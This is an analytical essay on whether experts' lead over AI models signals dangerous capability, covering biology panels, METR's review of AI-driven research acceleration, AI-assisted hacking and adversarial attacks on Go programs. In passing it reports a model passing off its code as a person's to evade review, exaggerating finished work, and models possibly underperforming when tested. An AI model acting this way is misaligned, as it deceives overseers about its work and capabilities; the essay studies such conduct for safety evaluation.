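The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower. Two of the three chemists rated Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third rated it 0. No expert has yet rated any model as world-leading.

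With three chemists, one person can change the result a great deal. Their median rating is 3 and their mean is 2, and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings is much larger than any change the panel saw between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The chemist who gave the lowest rating may have had higher standards or may have got less out of the model. Reviewers noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. The ratings therefore partly measure the experts' skill at using the model.

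A rating of 4 is also hard to give, because the rater has to recognise an insight that few experts could have supplied. A competent specialist who isn't one of those few might take the insight for a mistake, as Manheim's grandmasters would mark down a winning move they didn't understand. The absence of 4s is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

The experts' complaints about plain errors are more convincing, because a person can confirm an error without being better than the model overall. They found quantities that were wrong by orders of magnitude and figures the model had guessed. The model almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported a real paper's conclusions. It presented optimistic plans, then readily revised them when someone objected. Experts and generalists also agreed that it rarely had new ideas and kept arriving at the same design however they prompted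 it.

Most of this testing used an earlier version of the model, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. If Anthropic is right, the panel mostly evaluated a model that was weaker at science than the released one, so the results make the released model look further from CB-2 than it is.

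### Can a generalist with a model match a specialist?

A team exercise came closer to the question behind CB-2. Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Independent experts graded the plans.

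The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agrees. The specialists' small lead came from noticing technical details, including a trade-off between resistance genes that was missing from the model's output.

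Five teams are too few to measure the specialists' edge. Even if the two specialist teams had come first and second, luck alone would produce that result one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two teams out of five. The exercise is equally poor evidence that they have no edge. It also had no team working without the model for comparison. Seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have finished without it, but that is their own estimate after using it.

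When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The later exercises don't make the decision much clearer. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Each of two scenarios had 16 participants. In the first, 13 said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, and in the second, 14 said so. A team of specialists wrote the highest-rated report, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

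The graders also estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card had appeared about six weeks earlier. The teams' sixteen hours equal two working days, so by this estimate the model made them more than seven times as fast. Some of the increase since Opus 5.5 may come from differences between teams. Still, time saved rose quickly while feasibility stayed low, and the two measures support different levels of concern.

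The wording of the threshold determines which measure matters more. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which reviews the dangers from all its models, Anthropic accepted that the models may significantly help attackers but judged that they don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to explain why its models hadn't crossed the threshold.

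The change is defensible, because even a good search engine gives a well-resourced laboratory significant help, so the old wording could have covered almost any useful research tool. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also argues that companies should need a much stronger reason to loosen a commitment when a model is about to cross it. He has nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's decisions on CB-2. His remaining complaint is that nobody outside the company knows what score in the November exercise would have changed the decision.

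### From test scores to staff opinion

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that models could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

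Anthropic used to test for the first condition with fixed research tasks that human experts had also attempted. By September 2026 its models had passed the highest human scores on many of these tasks, and Anthropic didn't run them for Mythos 5.1. Such a test can show that a model is far from replacing researchers, because a model that fails at short tasks will presumably fail at long ones. Once a model outscores all the human experts, the test can't show whether replacement is near.

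Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the number of people surveyed and the coarseness and framing of the questions. It also pointed to earlier research showing that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so outsiders couldn't check the survey answers.

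A later survey shows how much depends on interpretation. In April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but the company put its effect on overall progress below a factor of two. Both can be true, because research also needs computing power. Suppose progress depends on labour and computing power in such a way that multiplying labour by u multiplies progress by

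uᵃ

where a, between 0 and 1, describes how much labour matters. With u = 4, progress doubles if a is 0.5 and rises by about 74% if a is 0.4. Anthropic's two numbers are compatible as long as labour accounts for less than half.

The fourfold gain may be too high. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that the company was indifferent between its current situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely. In a broader survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The wording of a question can therefore change the answer by a factor of two.

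Measuring output instead of opinion doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

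### The judgment on Mythos 5.1

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's extensive use of the model before release. The model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of a job it had finished, ignored key instructions and kept trying things that weren't working. The June card on Mythos 5 describes a case where that model tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

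These weaknesses are mostly failures of reliability. Anthropic is right to count them, because a researcher who behaved this way would be hard to employ, however clever. But reliability could improve faster than research skill, and a model that already has the skill might be able to replace a researcher soon after it learns to check its work. Anthropic reports that the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 are more modest than those of some earlier models.

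Anthropic has one internal test, CoBench, that comes close to real work. The model being tested gets a copy of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model compares its answer with the engineers' answer. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. According to Mowshowitz's review, the August Risk Report gave scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2.

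The best of these models is 22 points short of 85%, Anthropic's estimate of what a full replacement would score. Anthropic doesn't present that figure as a measured human baseline, so the shortfall isn't necessarily a capability gap. As with any answer key written by experts, a model could lose points for finding a deeper cause than the engineers did. The newer Mythos 5 also scored below Mythos Preview, so CoBench doesn't track general progress very closely.

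In the August Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident in that rating than in earlier reports. Its most concrete tests had saturated, and it saw early signs of a possible acceleration. Its indicators also lag, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration.

Outside testing of Mythos 5.1 broadly supported the company's judgment. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. The model was impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, where it got constant feedback on its score, but it remained below expert level on open-ended research and on evaluating conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic could review and edit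 METR's summary before METR approved it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second review was much more thorough. To assess how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, a small METR team studied the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About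 Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

In September, Anthropic had interpreted the same index differently, as a single jump with Mythos Preview in April followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this interpretation was defensible for the public models but doesn't hold once the unreleased ones are included. People outside the company could judge only from the public models.

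METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. The 80% matters because Anthropic's criterion is a doubling attributable to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then account for a factor of 1.72, which is below the threshold. At the same share, total progress would need to be 2.25 times as fast as before to cross it:

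1 + 0.8 × (2.25 − 1) = 2

METR's interval for the index includes the threshold of 2.25, so Anthropic could be above or below it. The estimate of 1.72 is relative to 2024 and 2025, when AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers. If these estimates are right, AI's total contribution, compared with a company that had no AI, must be larger than 1.72.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

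Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed in emphasis. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, whose central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible given the uncertainty in the estimate, but it determines whether the company counts as having crossed the threshold.

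Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't reanalyse it and have to trust METR's reading. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk under review. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that it relied on redacted evidence. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

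Anthropic still deserves some credit for giving METR access. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies themselves. Without METR's visit, the public would have had only Anthropic's own statement of "not yet by a factor of 2".

### Faster research with senior staff still ahead

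In September, Anthropic's senior researchers were still well ahead of Mythos 5.1, and by METR's estimate the company's progress had roughly doubled. These findings fit together because a model can speed people up without being able to replace any of them. Suppose AI takes over a share f of a researcher's work and does it k times as fast, while the researcher does the rest at the old speed. The researcher's overall speed is then multiplied by

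S = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If AI does 80% of the work 16 times as fast, S is 4. The remaining 20% might be choosing what to study and noticing when a result is wrong, and the model might be very bad at both. A tester who compared it with senior staff on that 20% would report a large, reassuring human lead, even though the work as a whole was moving four times as fast. If a is 0.5 in the earlier formula, this speedup would double progress.

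The gap in judgment would eventually limit this kind of acceleration. If the model can speed up only 80% of the work, the overall speedup can never exceed fivefold, however fast the model gets. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting that finding. Either the share of work that people must do themselves is still too small to matter much, or it is shrinking.

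So for AI research, the human lead was a poor guide to the danger the threshold was meant to detect. The acceleration condition is the better part of Anthropic's definition because it measures the outcome and doesn't require the model to match anyone. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, days after METR's report, it again decided that the threshold didn't apply. Mowshowitz, who had agreed with the company on biology, disagreed with this decision.

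### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers also define thresholds by comparison with people, but not always by whether a model can replace them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for biology. "High" covers a model that helps novices create known threats, much like CB-1. "Critical" includes a model that enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. A model could reach "Critical" while every expert was still ahead of it, because the threshold depends on how much more an expert can do with its help. Anthropic's old wording on new weapons was closer to this approach.

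For AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. This human benchmark is fairly ordinary, so a model should reach it well before it can replace senior staff. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. These levels resemble Anthropic's two conditions.

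The companies' reporting has differed more than their definitions. Anthropic publishes ratings from individual experts, while Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Reed and colleagues noted, left out even the experts' test scores. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice. Anthropic has taken the same precautionary approach with CB-1, and a company that does this doesn't need to measure the gap between experts and models precisely.

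### Thresholds that give no notice

An alarm set at a gap of zero goes off when the model has caught up with the experts. For CB-2 and Anthropic's first condition on AI research, catching up is the event the alarm is meant to warn about, so at best the alarm goes off as that event happens. If the company needs a few weeks of expert review to notice, the warning comes after the event, when its own staff may already be using the model.

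To get advance warning, a company has to set a threshold that models reach before they can replace experts. It could act when most experts on a panel rate a model at 3, or when graders can't distinguish generalists' plans from specialists'. The second has already happened in one exercise. Anthropic did respond to the general trend by restricting access to sensitive biology research more tightly for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than for weaker models, without declaring that they had reached CB-2. Those restrictions probably matter more for safety than the label does. But Anthropic imposed them at its own discretion, and outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold it hasn't written down.

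Acting early can block harmless work, which helps to explain why companies avoid committing to it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to Fable 5 by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to bar sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology.

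Even an alarm set at a rating of 3 would give advance warning only if someone could estimate how long models take to get from 3 to 4. The ratings so far provide no rate of progress to extrapolate, because they stayed level or fell between Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. If a later model jumped two levels at once, the panel's rating would be correct but would come too late to serve as a warning.

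The acceleration condition is meant to give earlier notice, but the acceleration itself shortens that notice. If stronger safeguards take nine months to build and models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, the models will make about 17 months' worth of progress at the old pace before the safeguards are ready. A company that set its warning threshold based on the old pace would need the warning to come eight months' worth of progress earlier to keep the same margin.

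## False alarms and missed dangers

Anthropic's research sped up while its senior staff were still well ahead of the models. The last premise of the warning argument is that danger rises as the human lead shrinks. If that is right, such cases should be rare. Tasks can be sorted by whether humans or models are ahead and by whether a model can do little or much harm, and there are real cases of all four combinations.

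| | Danger high | Danger low |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts ahead** | Break-ins with cheap AI hacking tools (autumn 2026) | Following an IKEA manual (May 2026) |
| **Experts level or behind** | Breaking into Zero Energy, a simulated company network (December 2026) | Playing Go |

The IKEA manuals and Zero Energy fit the premise. The cheap break-ins are a missed danger, and Go is a false alarm. Four examples are too few to show how common each combination is, but the two that don't fit help explain why the gap doesn't always reflect the danger.

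### Break-ins that took no special skill

In a November 2026 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The post concerns software that lets an AI model carry out much of an attack by itself. It was designed for testing defences, but attackers now run it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to other models.

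Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes officials as saying that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. But the software worked faster than people without it, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. An experienced hacker could presumably have carried out any one of these break-ins, so a tester who waited until no expert could beat the model would have given no warning of them.

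The software also helps people who know little about hacking. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) recounts an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, as described by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker told a model to find a way in, without explaining which services to try or how to scout them. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider insert commands into a website's database, although the attacker's instructions required no knowledge of such flaws.

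A low price makes more targets worth attacking. If a break-in is worth V to the attacker, an attempt costs c and the chance of success is p, the attacker gains on average when

pV > c

Suppose a skilled hacker charges $5,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an AI agent costs $50 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time. The hacker's success rate is 45 percentage points higher, but hiring the hacker is profitable only for targets worth more than $10,000, while using the agent is profitable for targets worth more than $1,000. Organisations worth between $1,000 and $10,000 to an attacker therefore become targets, even though the agent is far below the hacker's level.

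Attackers can also repeat a cheap attempt. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an agent with a 5% chance gets in at least once in 50 attempts with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The real figure is lower, because repetition doesn't help against a network with no hole that the model can find. But fifty copies can make those attempts at the same time, while fifty skilled hackers would be hard to hire. Speed also leaves defenders less time to fix their mistakes. The NCSC officials warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

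A defender of the warning argument could object that these experts are ahead only per attempt. An attacker who spends $5,000 can expect half a break-in from the hacker and five from the agent, so the experts are already behind per dollar. Measuring the lead per dollar would make the warning work in this case, but it would also cause many false alarms, because people are also behind per dollar at harmless work such as summarising emails and translating menus.

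The NCSC's evidence has limits. The attacks are noisy, so victims may notice and report them more often than quiet ones, and the officials think good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Evidence of harm can also arrive late. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that more vulnerabilities were coming to light but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC officials said the rise in attacks had begun in September.

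### When losing the lead did matter

Hacking also provides a case that fits the premise. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through one that represented a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models got through it in every completed run.

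Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No expert can score higher, so on this measure people can at best tie. They might still be better at staying hidden, which the cyber range didn't require because nobody was defending it. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave it a head start. The result therefore exaggerates what a member of the public could do to a real company. The NCSC still treated it as serious in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

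Even here, a shrinking gap would have given little warning. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never got through Zero Energy, and the next two succeeded in every completed run. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute admitted the speed of progress had surprised it. When it published the result on 1 December, attackers with cheaper models had been causing damage for about three months.

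### Ten years of false alarm in Go

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) states that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. So when Shin, the world's strongest player, played the program KataGo in July 2026, he received two extra stones at the start and a time advantage.

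Shin won the match 2–1. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, he had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He started 18.5 points ahead because of the handicap and won by 11.5, so KataGo recovered seven points against the world's top-ranked player.

A warning triggered whenever a model overtakes experts would have been a false alarm in Go for about a decade. KataGo can only play Go, and its skill doesn't transfer to anything harmful. But GPT-6 Astra is a general model, and whatever made it good at mathematics may also have made it better at hacking. When a general model overtakes experts in a harmless subject, that can still be a reason to check its abilities in harmful ones.

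Other false alarms come from crossings that never happened. A weak human baseline can produce one, and so can questions that leaked into the model's training data. Suppose a share c of the questions leaked and the model answers all of those correctly from memory. If it would score s on new questions, its measured score is

M = c + (1 − c)s

With s = 50% and c = 30%, the model scores 65%. Experts who average 60% then appear 5 points behind, although they are really 10 points ahead. Testers can prevent this by keeping the questions unpublished, as Dyno Therapeutics does with its RNA sequences.

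### The hole in KataGo's game

A model that is ahead on average can still be far behind in particular situations. The Go program KataGo picks its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. They then trained another program to beat it.

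This attacker trained by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies while planning. An early version got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker had more points. After Wang and colleagues blocked that trick, further training produced a better one, in which the attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. Its estimate often didn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

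The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take KataGo more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat any opponent. The underlying idea is simple, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that amateurs easily learn to recognise the ring shapes that the programs misjudge.

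An average can hide a weakness like this almost completely. Let ε be the share of positions that contain a dangerous ring, G₁ the capability gap in ordinary positions and G₂ the gap in ring positions:

G = (1 − ε)G₁ + εG₂

Suppose ε is 0.1%, G₁ is −30 points and G₂ is +90. Then G is −29.9, almost the same as if the weakness didn't exist. But ε is small only in ordinary games. An opponent who can steer every game toward a ring pushes ε close to 100% and G close to +90.

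KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness. From December 2022 they started 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version, even when that version used only 32 visits. But after the attacker trained further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested later repairs the same way, by training new attackers against each one. They tested newer versions of KataGo and a version that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to see whether KataGo's type was to blame. *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the research institute FAR.AI's website, gives one further result, for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits.

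| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differed as well, so the rise from 27% to 56% at 65,536 visits doesn't prove that the May 2024 version was weaker. The repairs did make attacks require more resources. Each repair worked well against the attacks it was built for but failed against new ones. Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An attacker that exploited it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, where KataGo still plays well above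 human strength.

If a program like KataGo were used for security, its average strength would be a poor guide to whether an attacker could get past it. A weaker reviewer can still be useful in such cases. For example, an amateur who knows about rings can tell that KataGo is losing while the program still estimates its chance of winning at 99%.

### When the human lead looks too big

Poor elicitation makes experts look further ahead than they are. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Wang and colleagues, for example, estimated that KataGo's network without search played about as well as one of Europe's top hundred players. A tester who left the search off would have concluded that the world's best professionals were still ahead, even though the same network with search was far stronger than any of them.

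For language models, much of the difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that guides its actions, manages its memory and determines when to involve a person. Loui told the CYBERWARCON hacker conference that many attacks used old models with weak safeguards. As Johnson explains, a sophisticated harness can turn even an easily available open model such as DeepSeek into a powerful hacking tool. A developer that tested such a model without a good harness would underestimate what attackers could do with it. Attackers can also improve their harnesses after the model's release, so the experts' lead can shrink without any change to the model.

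The number of attempts matters in the same way. On a test that allows one attempt, the invented agent with the 5% success rate would score 5%, while an attacker who can make 50 attempts might get in most of the time. Safeguards can also lower a score, since a refusal normally counts as a failure. The AI Security Institute therefore had a good reason to switch them off, even though the result then applies to a model that the public can't use.

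The human lead can also look larger than it is if a model detects that it is being tested and performs worse than it would in real use.

All of these errors lower the model's score and so raise the measured gap. A claim that experts are still ahead therefore needs evidence that testers worked hard to get the best out of the model. A claim that the model is ahead doesn't need that evidence but does need a sound human baseline and questions that haven't leaked.

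### How often would the alarm be right?

Even with perfect measurement, most alarms can be false if danger is rare. Suppose a company watches 100 domains, and models are near a dangerous level in 10 of them. If experts become scarce in 8 of those 10 and in 27 of the other 90, then 27 of the 35 alarms are false.

| | Near a dangerous level | Not near one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts scarce | 8 | 27 | 35 |
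| Experts available | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The alarm catches 8 of the 10 dangers (80%), but it goes off in 35 domains, so any given alarm has only a 23% chance of being right. By comparison, a domain picked at random has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and one where experts are still available has a 3% chance (2 in 65). The two dangers the alarm misses are cases like the cheap break-ins.

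The alarm would be right more than 23% of the time if models came near a dangerous level in more domains. If they did so in 30 of the 100 domains and the alarm's error rates stayed the same, it would go off in 24 dangerous domains and 21 harmless ones, and would be right 53% of the time.

A second sign can help much more. Suppose the company also tests whether novices do markedly better at harmful tasks with the model, and sees such uplift in 70% of dangerous domains but only 10% of harmless ones. If the two signs are independent within each kind of domain, the odds of danger are the original odds multiplied by the strength of each sign:

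(10/90) × (0.8/0.3) × (0.7/0.1) ≈ 2.07

Odds of 2.07 to 1 are a probability of 67%. The company gains this accuracy but misses more dangers, because on average the two signs appear together in only 5.6 of the 10 dangerous domains, while the first sign appears in 8.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the same general ability that makes experts scarce might also help novices do better. Suppose the uplift test gives a false positive in 30% of the 27 harmless domains with scarce experts, instead of 10%. Then both signs appear in 5.6 dangerous domains and 8.1 harmless ones, so a domain with both signs has a 41% chance of being dangerous. A second benchmark that compares the same model with the same experts would probably add even less information.

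Whether 23% is good enough depends on what the company does when the alarm goes off. If it cancels a release each time, it will be wrong in 27 cases out of 35, and its staff will soon stop taking the alarm seriously. False alarms are much easier to accept if the company only takes a closer look. Suppose, for illustration, that each study costs $200,000. Examining the 35 domains would then cost $7 million and find eight dangers, or $875,000 per danger. Studying all 100 domains would cost $13 million more, $20 million in total, and find only two more dangers, but a company might reasonably pay that if missing one could be catastrophic.

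The closer look is difficult in practice because the alarm goes off just when experts who can beat the model are hard to find, so a study that depends on them may be impossible. A study of what novices can do with the model is easier to staff. It would also have a better chance of catching something like the attack in Argentina, where the person giving the instructions didn't need to be an expert.

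## Measuring progress by outcomes, proofs and head-to-head contests

A study of what novices can do with a model doesn't need an expert who can beat it, because the testers measure how far the novices get. Other evaluations don't need one either, as long as something other than a reviewer's opinion determines what is correct or who has won.

### Answers that nobody had to work out

A biologist who switches off one gene in a batch of cells knows which gene it was. A tester can give a model the data from those cells, ask it to name the gene, and check its answer, even if no expert could have identified the gene from the data alone. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 99 questions based on this idea.

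Experts in the field base each question on a real dataset with a property that an experiment controlled or a separate test confirmed. In one question, the model must identify the virus that infected a patient, using RNA sequences from a sample. A laboratory test had already identified the virus. The question writer removes the label and submits a notebook showing that the data contain the signal, which is easier than finding it from scratch. The model gets the data, standard software and access to public databases. It may use any method and is graded only on its final answer.

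An answer key made from a scientist's conclusions would be less reliable. In 2011 a paper reported that a genetic variant predicts who responds to the diabetes drug metformin. A year later a study of people with pre-diabetes found no such effect, and an analysis of five pooled groups of patients found a smaller one. A tester would have marked the same answer right or wrong depending on which of these papers supplied the key.

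Up to five experts tried each question from scratch. Seventy-six questions were solved by at least one expert, and another 27 were solved by none. Four of those 27 turned out to be broken, so Anthropic removed them and kept the other 23 as "human-difficult". Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at the time, averaged 30% on these over five attempts at each question.

People scored 0% on the same 23 questions, but only because Anthropic selected the questions they had failed. Suppose every expert has a 20% chance of solving a certain question. All five fail with probability

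0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

and the question then counts as human-difficult, although a sixth expert would still have a 20% chance. To find out how far ahead the model is on the 23 questions, Anthropic would have to give them to new experts.

Luck affects the model's score too. Anthropic let Mythos Preview analyse the results, and it looked at how consistently an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had solved each question. Among the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it got 86% right in at least four of five attempts. Among the human-difficult ones, that share fell to 44%, and it got another 44% right only once or twice. If a question has ten plausible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 41% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right at least four times. Repeated success is therefore much better evidence that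 the model can solve a question, unless it favours the right answer for a bad reason, such as always guessing the most common organ.

A question that neither people nor models have solved may be very hard or impossible. The notebook doesn't show which, because its author already knew the answer and where to look. Only a reliable success shows that a question is solvable, so until then nobody knows the highest possible score. Mythos Preview was close to the maximum if only 10 of the 23 questions are solvable (43%), but less than halfway to it if all 23 are.

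By November 2026 this had become a practical problem. In Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), an outside test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.1% across both kinds of question, and the next four models scored between 79% and 80%. GPT-6 Astra's 56 wrong attempts and score of 79.26% imply 90 questions, each attempted three times, so chance moves each score by about 4 points. The leaders are therefore too close to rank. It is also unclear whether the benchmark is saturated or scores have merely stalled, because nobody knows the highest achievable score.

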